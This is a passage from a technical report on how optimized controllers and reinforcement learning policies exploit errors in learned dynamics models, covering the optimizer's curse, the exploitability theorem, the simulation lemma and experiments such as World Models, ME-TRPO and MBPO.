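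In the hover tasks, DAgger eventually outperformed the expert, even though Ross and Bagnell had designed the expert from the true dynamics. The expert relied on a linear approximation around the hover state, and noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that state. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter visited.

The comparisons separate the effects of the two kinds of data the method mixes, exploration data and data from the new policies. The batch method used the same exploration distributions and the same amount of data, but no data from the new policies. Abbeel and Ng's method used data from the new policies but did no exploration after the first round, which is why Ross and Bagnell think it stopped improving. As exploration data become a smaller share of the total, a model that can't fit all the data will fit them poorly. The results support using both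 kinds of data, but they come from only one simulator. Crashes there did no damage, and during hover training the simulation stopped any run that strayed too far.

### Identification for control

DAgger formalizes what control engineers already did: fit a model, design a controller, test it, and collect more data if the result is poor. Control theorists began studying this loop around 1990, in a branch of the field called identification for control. Gevers (2005) explains in *Identification for Control* that the best model depends on the controller that engineers will design from it. Choosing a model is therefore circular in the same way as choosing a conformal margin.

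Gevers illustrates how much a model's quality depends on the controller, using the plant ẏ = −y + u and the model ẏ = u. Under a constant input, the model looks very poor because its output grows forever while the plant's settles. Under strong feedback towards a target y*, with u = 100(y* − y), the plant settles at about 0.99y* and the model at y*, at almost the same speed. The model is therefore adequate for designing that controller.

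*Accurate identification for control* (Schrama, 1992) shows that how well a model matches a plant without feedback can be a poor guide to the controller it produces. Schrama simulated a ninth-order plant (one with nine state variables) and approximated it with fifth-order models. He repeated two steps 19 times, fitting a model to the plant's behaviour under the current controller and then using it to design a slightly more demanding controller. The first model, fitted without feedback, matched the plant almost perfectly at the frequencies where the plant responds most strongly, but a controller designed from it for the final level of performance would have destabilized the plant. Of the models Schrama compared, the last one matched the plant worst without feedback but led to the best controller, about as good as one designed from the plant itself.

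Schrama raised the demands gradually because each model was accurate only for the old controller, and a very different controller could perform far worse than predicted. In this report's terms, small steps limit the closed-loop distribution shift.

The conditions under which data are collected also matter when the model has exactly the right form. In a simulation that Gevers describes, the task is to find the highest feedback gain that is safe for every model consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence. The true limit is 2.2. Across 100 experiments with 1,000 data points each, the average gain found was 1.36 using data collected without feedback. Data collected under feedback raised the average to 2.04, allowing a much less cautious controller.

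*Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes* (Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers, 1995) showed that alternating between identification and control design with simplified models is not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (Gevers, 2001) reports that in practice most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and that divergence typically occurred only when engineers continued beyond them. One response was to drop the model and adjust the controller directly from experiments on the plant. At the chemical company Solvay, this cut the variance in several control loops by 25 to 87 per cent, usually within two to six rounds.

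DAgger adds a guarantee, but pooling all the data can make the model less accurate under the current controller. Schrama's last model was useful because it was accurate under one controller, even though it was wrong elsewhere. A model of the same order fitted to data from all 19 controllers would have had to give up some of that accuracy to fit the rest of the data. In Ross and Bagnell's theorem, this effect appears in e*, which is large when no single model fits all the data. *Forgetting to Improve* (2026) instead removes some of the old data to reduce the model's uncertainty in the region that matters for the current policy.

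### What later theory changed

Even when the data come from the right places, prediction error treats all mistakes alike. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one decision determines whether the system enters a high-cost state. One model is right about that decision and wrong everywhere else, while another is wrong only about that decision. Maximum likelihood selects the second model, which leads to the worse policy. The paper instead fits the model to predict the future cost of the next state, which favours the first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such methods a partial answer and says that calibration outside the data distribution remains an open problem.

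Vemula and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for planning by improving the policy only at states from the exploration distribution, instead of finding the best policy for the whole model. On Ross and Bagnell's helicopter task, this gave a better policy from the same amount of real data and took far less computation. However, the ratio c(π′) remains in their theorem and now also multiplies the planning error, so the method depends more heavily on good exploration data.

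*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) proves that the engineer doesn't always have to supply a good exploration distribution, because it can be enough that one exists. For any data distribution, consider the largest ratio between the probability that a policy under consideration visits a state and action and the probability of that pair in the data. Coverability is the smallest value of this largest ratio that any single distribution could achieve. If it is small, an algorithm that always tries the most promising policy still consistent with its data learns efficiently without knowing that distribution. The result applies to algorithms that estimate future reward directly, without a model of the dynamics, and it assumes that the class of estimates is rich enough to contain every update.

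The distribution must cover all the policies, though. Xie and colleagues also prove that it is not enough for a distribution to exist that covers a single good policy. Such a distribution always exists, because the good policy's own visited distribution covers it, so its existence gives the learner no information. Ross and Bagnell need to cover only one good policy because they assume that the engineer can already sample from a distribution that covers it.

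## Why optimization seeks out model error

A new controller can encounter model errors by accident because it visits states that the data hardly cover. Optimization makes this more likely. An optimizer compares many controllers by their predicted performance, and a controller can rank highest either because it is good or because the model overestimates its performance. The model's errors therefore tend to favour the selected controller more than one picked at random, even if both visit states equally far from the data.

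Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, the expected total discounted reward it earns on the plant, and let V̂(π) be the value predicted by the learned model. (Higher is better, unlike the cost J of the previous section.) Then

V̂(π) = V(π) + b(π),

where b(π) is the value error. If an engineer chooses π without consulting the model, b(π) may be positive or negative. An optimizer chooses the policy with the largest sum, and a large sum is evidence of a large b as well as a large V.

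The value error depends on the direction of the residual as well as its size. Take a deterministic plant, a single initial state and a discount rate ρ, and let v̂(x) be the predicted value of following π from state x. If v̂ is smooth, differentiating e^(−ρt) v̂(x(t)) along the plant's trajectory and integrating gives

b(π) = −∫ e^(−ρt) ⟨∇v̂, ε⟩ dt.

The model overrates a policy when the plant repeatedly moves less than predicted towards states of high predicted value. Among policies that perform equally well on the real plant, the optimizer picks the one the model overrates most. The robust barrier condition guards against the same kind of error for the barrier function h, where the residual points against the gradient of h.

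### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis. Someone who always picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The proof takes one line. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest predicted value and π* the one with the highest true value. Then

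V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − V(π*) ≥ V̂(π*) − V(π*).

The left inequality holds because π* is truly at least as good as π̂, and the right one holds because the predicted value of π̂ is at least as high as that of π*. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero over the data sets the engineer might have collected. The left-hand side, which is the amount by which the value of π̂ is overestimated, therefore averages zero or more.

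Its size is easiest to see when all the policies are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The winner is then the policy with the largest error. Smith and Winkler calculated the average overrating for up to 10 alternatives. The larger cases below follow from the formula for the expected maximum in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

| Equally good policies compared | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
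|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

A policy drawn at random from the 1,000 would have an average error of zero.

Overrating is greatest when the alternatives have equal true values. With three alternatives whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overrating falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best alternative 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the average overrating is 0.07, and the highest estimate belongs to the best alternative 98 per cent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error that had made the curse look weaker in the original paper, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, for example.

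How much the selected policy is overrated also depends on the correlation between errors. Suppose two policies are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high three times out of four, so the average overrating is 0.5. The average is 0 if the errors always agree and 1 if they always disagree. Policies that pass through the same states of the same learned model share many of their errors, so selecting from 1,000 similar controllers may produce only as much overrating as selecting from a much smaller number of independent ones.

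If a model's errors are normally distributed, a long search looks fairly harmless, because going from a thousand policies to a million raises the overrating of the chosen policy by only half. But learned models may have rarer and larger errors. Suppose the model is exact for 99.9 per cent of equally good policies and enormously overrates the rest. A policy chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being overrated. If the search instead picks the policy the model rates highest from 1,000 independent policies, that chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 policies it is almost certain that the chosen one is overrated.

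The policy with the highest predicted value may still be a good choice even if that value is an overestimate. If the true values and errors of 1,000 policies are all independent standard normal variables, the selected policy's predicted value averages 4.58, and half of that is error. Its true value averages 2.29, far above the average policy's zero but below the best policy's average of 3.24. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, treats overestimation and regret (the loss from not choosing the best) as separate problems and finds that the right correction depends on which one matters to the decision-maker. Smith and Winkler's correction combines each estimate with a prior estimate, which would halve every predicted value in this example. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions.

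### Errors that fresh data repeat

If the model's errors come from noise in the data, the engineer can re-evaluate the chosen controller with a second model fitted to fresh data. The second model's errors are independent of the choice, so on average it doesn't overrate the controller. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this remedy fails when the model is biased.

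In their example, a single input t between 0 and 1 determines the outcome. Suppose the outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. The engineer has unlimited noiseless data, spread evenly over all inputs, and fits a straight line through the origin. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.995 and a root-mean-square error of only 0.058. For an input drawn at random, the line underestimates the outcome by 0.0025 on average. But the optimizer picks t = 1, where the line overestimates the outcome most, predicting 0.995 when the true outcome is 0.

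Refitting the model to fresh data would produce the same line and the same wrong prediction. A more flexible model can represent the drop, but Bastani and colleagues show that regularization, which engineers use to stop flexible models from fitting noise, can cause the same problem. Regularization pulls predictions towards a default value where data are sparse. This bias is small on average over the data but can be large for the decisions the optimizer picks.

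To see how large the effect could be in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, and built the simulation so that no assignment rule could beat random assignment. Evaluating an optimized rule with a fitted model still gave an apparent gain in employment of about 60 per cent. Published studies of real programmes had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent by similar methods. The method would have shown large gains whether or not they were real. The published gains may still be real, and the researchers behind one of the studies have since established gains without relying on a model. Bastani and colleagues also found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*. Of these, 53 evaluated their policies with a fitted model, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimized against.

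### Verification as a filter

Checking controllers on a model also selects for favourable errors, even if nobody maximizes anything. Suppose an engineer generates candidate controllers, verifies each one on the model, and keeps those that pass. Any unsafe controllers that remain are ones whose failures the model's error masks.

Suppose that every safe candidate passes and that the model masks the failure of 2 per cent of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

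| Truly safe candidates | Safe and pass | Unsafe and pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 500 | 10 | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 18 | 15 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 | about 20 | 66 per cent |
| none | 0 | 20 | 100 per cent |

Verification catches 98 per cent of unsafe candidates in every row. The rows differ in how rare safe controllers are, and safe controllers are likely to be rare when the task is hard. Even if none of the candidates is safe, an engineer who tries up to 200 of them has a 98 per cent chance of finding one that passes.

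The calculation assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes about the model itself, that the candidates come from a source unrelated to the model's errors, and that safe candidates never fail the check. If a cautious margin rejects half of the safe candidates, the unsafe share in the 10 per cent row rises from 15 to 26 per cent. The assumption about the source of the candidates is the least realistic, because engineers usually optimize candidates on the same model they later use for verification. The optimizer then favours candidates whose failures the model masks. If this raised the masked fraction from 2 to 10 per cent, the unsafe share in that row would rise from 15 to 47 per cent.

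*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the general form of this effect, in which people overvalue an uncertain prospect when they accept it because its estimate exceeds a threshold. For example, if all candidates have a true value of 0 and their estimates have standard normal errors, about 2.3 per cent of the estimates exceed 2, and those average 2.37.

A valid margin can remove the problem. If the residual is at most r at every state and input that any candidate visits, the barrier proof applies to all the candidates, so no unsafe one can pass a check that uses the margin r. The masked fraction is then zero, however rare safe controllers are and however many candidates the engineer tries.

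The bound has to hold for all the candidates at once. If an engineer instead calibrates a separate bound for each of 20 candidates, each correct with 95 per cent confidence and independently of the others, the probability that at least one bound is too small is 64 per cent. A bound that is too small makes its candidate more likely to pass. To guard against this, the engineer could allow each bound a twentieth of the permitted error probability, or choose a controller first and then calibrate on new runs of that controller alone. Calibrating a bound only under the old policy does neither of these things.

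Even a valid safety margin does not correct the model's performance predictions. Among the controllers that are truly safe, the optimizer will still tend to pick one whose performance the model overestimates.

### Every imperfect model reverses some ranking

Could a model be imperfect and still give an optimizer nothing to exploit? Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that in a certain sense it almost never can. ("World model" is another name for a learned model of the dynamics.) They define exploitation through rankings. Given a reward function and a set of policies, a plant and a model are exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

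V(π) > V(π′) and V̂(π′) > V̂(π).

The scalar plant from the discussion of exchangeability is a simple example, since its model has the wrong sign for the input's effect. If higher values of x earn more reward, a constant input of 0.3 earns more than −0.3 on the model but less on the plant.

The theorem concerns systems with finitely many states and actions, where a policy specifies the probability of each action in each state. A pair of dynamics is equivalent on a set of policies if both rank the policies in the same way, and trivial if at least one gives them all the same value. The theorem states that if a set of policies contains an open set, every pair that is neither equivalent nor trivial on it is exploitable on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

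The theorem rules out a middle case in which the model fails to distinguish some policies but never ranks two of them in the wrong order.

The proof uses the gradients of V and V̂ with respect to the action probabilities, written g and ĝ, both evaluated at the same policy in the open set.

1. If g and ĝ point along different lines, some direction of change raises V and lowers V̂. A small step in that direction and a small step the opposite way give two policies that the plant and the model rank in opposite orders.
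2. If g and ĝ point in exactly opposite directions, a step along g does the same.
3. The remaining possibility is that g and ĝ point in the same direction wherever neither is zero. Value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions a relation of this kind extends from a small open set to the whole space of policies. V̂ is then constant wherever V is constant and rises wherever V rises, so plant and model rank all policies in the same way. That makes them equivalent, a case already set aside.

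The result covers the set of all policies that don't change over time. It also covers the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best value, and the set of those that almost always choose the same action in a given state, so an engineer can't avoid it by considering only good or nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't cover a finite list of controllers. If an engineer compares ten designs, and the model's value errors are all less than half the smallest difference in true value between any two designs, the model ranks all ten correctly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition that determines when this is possible for a finite list.

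### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

A reversal matters little if the values involved are nearly equal. To determine how large reversals can get, Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which bounds any policy's value error in terms of the model's one-step error.

Let the reward at each step be known and lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the plant's distribution of next states and the model's. With discount factor β, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − β), roughly the number of steps that count, and no policy can have a value above h. The original lemma states that for every policy

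|b(π)| ≤ h(h − 1)δ.

The factor h(h − 1) is the same as H in Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which uses an average model error where the lemma uses the largest. The factor grows with the square of the horizon because an error at one step changes all later states, and errors can occur at every step.

For long horizons this limit is far too high. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further δ of the probability at every step, so with δ = 0.01 it has misplaced 200 per cent after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two distributions of states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least 13 per cent remains after 200 steps. Summing over time gives

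|b(π)| ≤ B, where B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

With δ = 0.01 and h = 100, the original limit is 99, almost the largest value possible, while B is about 50. No smaller limit holds in general, because the value error is exactly B when the plant stays in a rewarding state forever but the model predicts that it leaves permanently with probability δ at each step.

To ignore small reversals, Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance, written τ here. A plant and a model are τ-exploitable if two policies satisfy

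V(π) − V(π′) > τ and V̂(π′) − V̂(π) > τ.

Adding the two inequalities gives

[V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π′) − V(π′)] > 2τ.

Neither bracket can exceed B, so a reversal of this size requires B > τ. As long as B ≤ τ, there is none. Solving B = τ for h gives the safe horizon:

H_safe = ½ [1 + τ + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)].

For τ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11. So if the model misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability at each step and the effective horizon is at most 11 steps, the model cannot rank one policy above another by more than one step's full reward when the second is actually better by more than that amount.

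| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon for τ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

For a fixed tolerance, making the horizon ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. If the tolerance can grow with the horizon, and is set at 10 per cent of the largest possible value, B ≤ τ becomes h ≤ 1 + 0.11/δ, so ten times the horizon requires only about ten times the accuracy.

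### How much harm a reversal does

The theorem proves that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that an optimizer will select the worse of the two. If both policies are poor, the optimizer discards them both.

Even if the model reverses the order of the top-ranked settings, the loss may be small. Suppose a controller has one adjustable parameter θ, the true value of a setting is −½θ², and the model adds an error of 0.1θ. The best setting is θ = 0, and the optimizer picks θ = 0.1. The model ranks these two settings in the wrong order, but the loss on the plant is only 0.005. For small, smooth errors like this one, the loss grows with the square of the error's slope. The straight-line example of Bastani and colleagues had a large loss because the true outcome fell abruptly where the model predicted a continued rise.

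Lobel and Parr show that, in general, the policy that is best on the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2B, since at worst the model overrates the first by B and underrates the second by B. At the safe horizon, where B = τ, the loss is at most 2τ. This bound is more useful to an engineer than knowing that there is no τ-exploitation. Suppose that two policies have predicted values of 5.0 and 4.9 and true values of 0 and 10. The optimizer picks the worthless one, but the pair doesn't count as a reversal at τ = 1 because the predicted values differ by only 0.1. The definition of τ-exploitation therefore permits this loss of 10, which the condition B ≤ τ would rule out.

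The actual size of reversals depends heavily on the system. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculated the largest reversal for several models of a three-state system with an effective horizon of 10, among policies that mix two actions in the same proportion in every state. One model with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, compared with a theoretical maximum of 8.79. Another was more accurate, with δ = 0.64, but its largest reversal was 4.35. A third, with δ = 0.14, had no reversals. The largest one-step error is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a particular model is, although no better guarantee is possible from δ alone.

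Exploitation is not inevitable in experiments either. The returns predicted in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tended to be lower than the actual returns, and *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports predicted returns close to the actual ones for one task. Both methods use the model to predict only a short way ahead.

For controllers of physical machines, the largest gap in the theory is that it covers only finitely many states and actions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work, and the safe-horizon formula doesn't carry over directly. If the plant and the model are both deterministic, a model that gets the next position wrong by a millimetre assigns zero probability to the state that occurs. The total variation distance is then 1, the same as for an error of a kilometre, and the formula gives a safe horizon of 1 + τ. A useful version would need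 an error measure that accounts for distance, as the residual does. An engineer would also have to know δ for every state and action, including those the data never covered.

### Related failures and the history of the term

Several other failures of learned models look similar to exploitation, and may occur together with it.

Reward hacking does not require model error. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 by the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions on one plant, the one the designers wrote down and the one they meant. If a car's reward counts distance travelled and the car drives in circles, the designers wrote the wrong reward. If the car brakes too late because the model overestimates the car's braking force, the optimizer has exploited the model. Running the policy on the plant distinguishes the two, because measured reward falls short of the prediction only in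 the case of exploitation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that one can turn any exploitable pair of models into a case of reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward function. The converse fails because, if the reward depends only on the action, two reward functions can rank policies in opposite orders while the dynamics make no difference to any policy's value.

Compounding error is the growth of prediction error along a trajectory, and it affects even unoptimized policies. *Physical AI* (2026) lists both compounding error and model exploitation as hazards of training on long simulated trajectories. Long trajectories give an optimizer more errors to exploit, but exploitation can happen in a single step, as in the straight-line example.

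Objective mismatch, the problem that Vemula and colleagues addressed, arises earlier, when the engineer fits the model to minimize prediction error instead of control cost. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats mismatch and the exploitation of model errors as separate limitations. In exploitation, the model overestimates the controller's performance, but mismatch can produce a poor controller even if the model underestimates that controller's performance.

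Researchers described this problem before it had its current name. Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) describes a simulated cart that had to move to a target quickly without dropping a pole balanced on it. A policy planned as if the learned model were correct succeeded from a distance of 12 units but crashed from further away, because the best path on the model strayed far from the data. The "exploiting" in the title refers to the designer's use of uncertainty estimates to make the planner more cautious, not to the planner's exploitation of model error. In robotics, Jakobi and colleagues had written in 1995 about the gap between simulation and reality, which controllers optimized in a simulator can exploit.

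According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers used the terms "model bias" and "compounding error" from about 2011. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a planner can overfit a model learned from scarce data, and that planning over a shorter horizon helps. By 2018, Kurutach and colleagues were describing policies that exploit the regions where a model has little data. The term "model exploitation" became established after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019, who still put it in quotation marks.

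Papers define exploitation differently. *RENEW* (2026) uses the term for cases where a policy being optimized on a model finds transitions that the model gets wrong and earns high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment. Under the ranking definition of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a model can be exploitable even if no optimizer picks one of the misranked policies.

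## Model exploitation in reinforcement learning experiments

A policy that does well on a learned model and badly in reality may have exploited the model's errors, or the model may be so inaccurate that it predicts too high a return (total reward) even for policies that were not optimized on it. To isolate exploitation, an experiment has to show that optimization caused the overestimate or made it worse. Researchers can hold the model fixed and measure whether the gap between predicted and real return grows as the optimizer works, or compare the optimized policy with one that never trained on the model. Sometimes the policy's behaviour is enough evidence, because it depends on something that happens only in the model.

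The experiments that defined the problem date from 2018 and 2019. In these and many later ones, the "real" environment is a video game or a hand-written physics simulator, and the learned model imitates it. This makes real returns easy to measure, but such experiments do not show how large the effect is on physical machines.

### The extinguished fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. The experiment had five steps:

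1. An agent acting at random played 10,000 games.
2. One neural network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers.
3. Another network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current numbers, the action and its own memory of the game so far.
4. An evolutionary search tuned a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible inside this model.
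5. The finished controller played the real game.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These movements don't have this effect in the real game, so the behaviour is direct evidence that the controller was exploiting the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still uses it as an example of an agent exploiting a flaw in its model.

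Ha and Schmidhuber offer two explanations. The training data came from random play, so a skilled controller reached situations the model had hardly seen. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which let the search find ways to manipulate that memory directly.

Their remedy was to make the model more random. The model predicts a probability distribution over what happens next and draws the next state from it. A setting called the temperature controls how much these draws vary. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely outcome, and at a high one it often picks unlikely outcomes. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The numbers after ± give the spread between games.

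| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not given | 210 ± 108 |

The top row has the largest gap but is poor evidence of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the model gets stuck in outcomes where the monsters never shoot fireballs, whatever the agent does. Almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100, so the optimizer had nothing to exploit. The table does not give the score of random play inside the model, which would have shown how much of each gap came from optimization.

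Raising the temperature made less likely outcomes, such as a monster firing, more common in the simulated game, so the game became dangerous again. It also made tricks that depend on one exact response from the model unreliable, because the controller had to survive many different continuations. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the simulated one, and its real score was well above the 820 of the best entry on the public leaderboard.

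Raising the temperature also made the simulated game harder. At 1.30, it was so difficult that the controller learned less, and its score in the real game fell to 753, though scores also varied less from game to game. Scores in the model can't be used to choose the temperature, because they fall steadily as it rises and would have favoured 0.10. Finding the best setting required testing in the real environment, which is easy in Doom but may not be on a physical machine.

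### One network and many

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, recorded exploitation as it developed. They used six simulated bodies, including a swimmer, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Their basic method repeated three steps. The current policy collects data, a neural network learns to predict the change of state at each time step, and an optimizer uses the network's predictions to improve the policy until the predicted return stops rising.

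With a single network on the swimmer task, the predicted return rose during each round of optimization while the real return fell. The network did not change within a round, so the growing gap between the two returns came from changes to the policy. Closed-loop distribution shift could also widen the gap, but shift alone does not explain why the errors favoured the policy in every round. The swimmer run is therefore better evidence of exploitation than any gap measured only at the end of training, although it covers only one task.

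Testing the policy from fresh initial states on the same network didn't solve the problem, because the network kept making the same mistakes. Kurutach and colleagues instead trained an ensemble, a set of networks fitted to the same data that differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the data. The ensemble has two uses:

- **Training:** at every simulated step, a network picked at random predicts the next state.
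- **Stopping:** after every five policy updates, each network estimates whether the policy has improved. Optimization continues while more than 70 per cent of them agree that it has, with some tolerance for brief dips.

With five networks, at least four must agree. An error in only one network can't mislead the policy much, but one shared by all five passes both checks. Networks fitted to the same data may well share errors where those data are misleading.

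Five networks did better than one, and performance kept improving with 10 and 20. The improvement was largest on the ant and half-cheetah, whose dynamics are harder to learn. The full method matched the best model-free methods with about a hundredth of the data.

How the networks were combined also mattered. Using the mean or median of the five predictions did not prevent overfitting, and performance on the half cheetah declined late in training. This makes sense because combining them this way still produces a single deterministic model with fixed errors. Picking a network at random adds noise only where the networks disagree. This works much like Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature, but barely changes predictions in regions the networks have learned well.

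Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping each round according to the real return, which they could measure because the environment was a simulator. This was not the best rule, because it was so cautious that the policy explored too little and the next model had poor training data. Some overoptimization may therefore be useful when a failed policy collects data where the model was wrong, although each such failure could do damage on a physical machine.

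### Short rollouts

Janner and colleagues kept the ensemble but changed how the optimizer used it. Earlier methods simulated long trajectories, called rollouts, from the start of the task. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), picks states the real system has already visited and simulates only k steps from each. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, then trains on many of these short rollouts.

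The argument for short rollouts is a bound on how far the policy's real value V(π) can fall below V_k(π), the value estimated with k-step rollouts. For rewards between 0 and 1, it simplifies to

V(π) ≥ V_k(π) − 2h(hβ^k p + km).

As before, β is the discount factor and h the effective horizon. The number p bounds how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the old policy, which collected the data, and m bounds the model's average one-step error under the new policy. The term with p accounts for starting from states that the old policy visited, and it shrinks as k grows. The term km is the accumulated model error. Adding one more step improves the bound if β^k p is larger than m.

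If m is at least as large as p, the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. Worst-case theory always gives this result because it sets m equal to the model's error on the old data plus 2p. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grows in practice. They trained a model on one policy's data and tested it on the policies that further optimization produced. The error rose as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

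With β = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the best rollout length is 11 steps if m is 0.09 and 69 steps if m is 0.05. The formula is useful only as a guide to this trade-off, because in the 69-step case it allows a shortfall of about 1,690, even though no policy can have a value above 100.

Janner and colleagues compared four settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

| Rollout length | Result |
|---|---|
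| 1 step | kept much of the benefit of using a model |
| 1 step, rising to 15 during training | best |
| 200 steps | model still fairly accurate, but policy learning worse than with short rollouts |
| 500 steps | model too inaccurate for effective learning |

They then tested for exploitation by comparing the trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment. The two were highly correlated. On the other tasks, where the models were not necessarily as accurate, predicted returns tended to be too low.

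This is counter-evidence because MBPO optimizes hard, with 20 to 40 policy updates for each real time step, so one would expect inflated predictions from the optimizer's curse. The result shows that a policy can be trained extensively on an imperfect model without the model badly overestimating its performance. This is consistent with the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which proves that misranked policies exist but not that an optimizer will select them.

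This result doesn't rule out that optimization added some favourable error. If errors in the model usually make the simulated robot stumble, the model will underrate most policies, and selection may offset only part of that underestimate. Separating the two effects would require comparing the predicted and real returns of policies that nobody had optimized on the model. Besides short rollouts, MBPO used an ensemble of seven networks and kept collecting real data with the current policy. Janner and colleagues credit the ensemble and the short rollouts together.

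Later work found that MBPO's success did not carry over to every benchmark. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran it with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another benchmark of simulated bodies, and examined six on which it failed to improve the policy. The paper attributes these failures to the model-generated data, because MBPO without them reduces to soft actor-critic. This is evidence that simulated data can harm learning even when rollouts are short, but not that the policy exploited the model's errors, since data can be useless to a learner without making any policy look good.

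### Replanning at every step

*Dream-MPC* (May 2026) uses its model while the controller is running. At each step, a learned policy proposes five action sequences, and the planner improves each one with a single gradient step through the model. It applies the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

The exploitation test used Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. The planner looked 15 steps ahead. Over ten episodes with each of three separately trained agents, the differences between predicted and actual returns were small. The paper concludes that the policy may not exploit the model, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are the reasons. The version tested did not penalize uncertain predictions, as the method does elsewhere, so a penalty can't explain the result.

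Weak optimization might explain the small gap. The planner makes 75 model predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an earlier planner in the same comparison. The 75-prediction planner also averaged only 147 out of 1,000 on Acrobot Swingup, so the test covers behaviour far from the best possible. The small gap is still evidence against severe exploitation on this task, but the test used a single horizon and a single level of search effort, so it can't show which feature of the method kept the gap small.

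### Repairing a model from preferences

The methods so far limit how an optimizer uses a flawed model. *RENEW* (July 2026) tries to correct the model without collecting new demonstrations, using judgments of which of two simulated transitions is more realistic.

If the model gives transitions A and B the probabilities p_A and p_B, the method treats p_A/(p_A + p_B) as the probability that a person would judge A more realistic. Training on people's answers raises the probability of realistic transitions relative to unrealistic ones. The question has to be about realism, not success. In the paper's example, a simulated agent reaches the exit of a maze in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. If people were asked which run is better, they might choose the shorter one, and training on that answer would reinforce the model's error.

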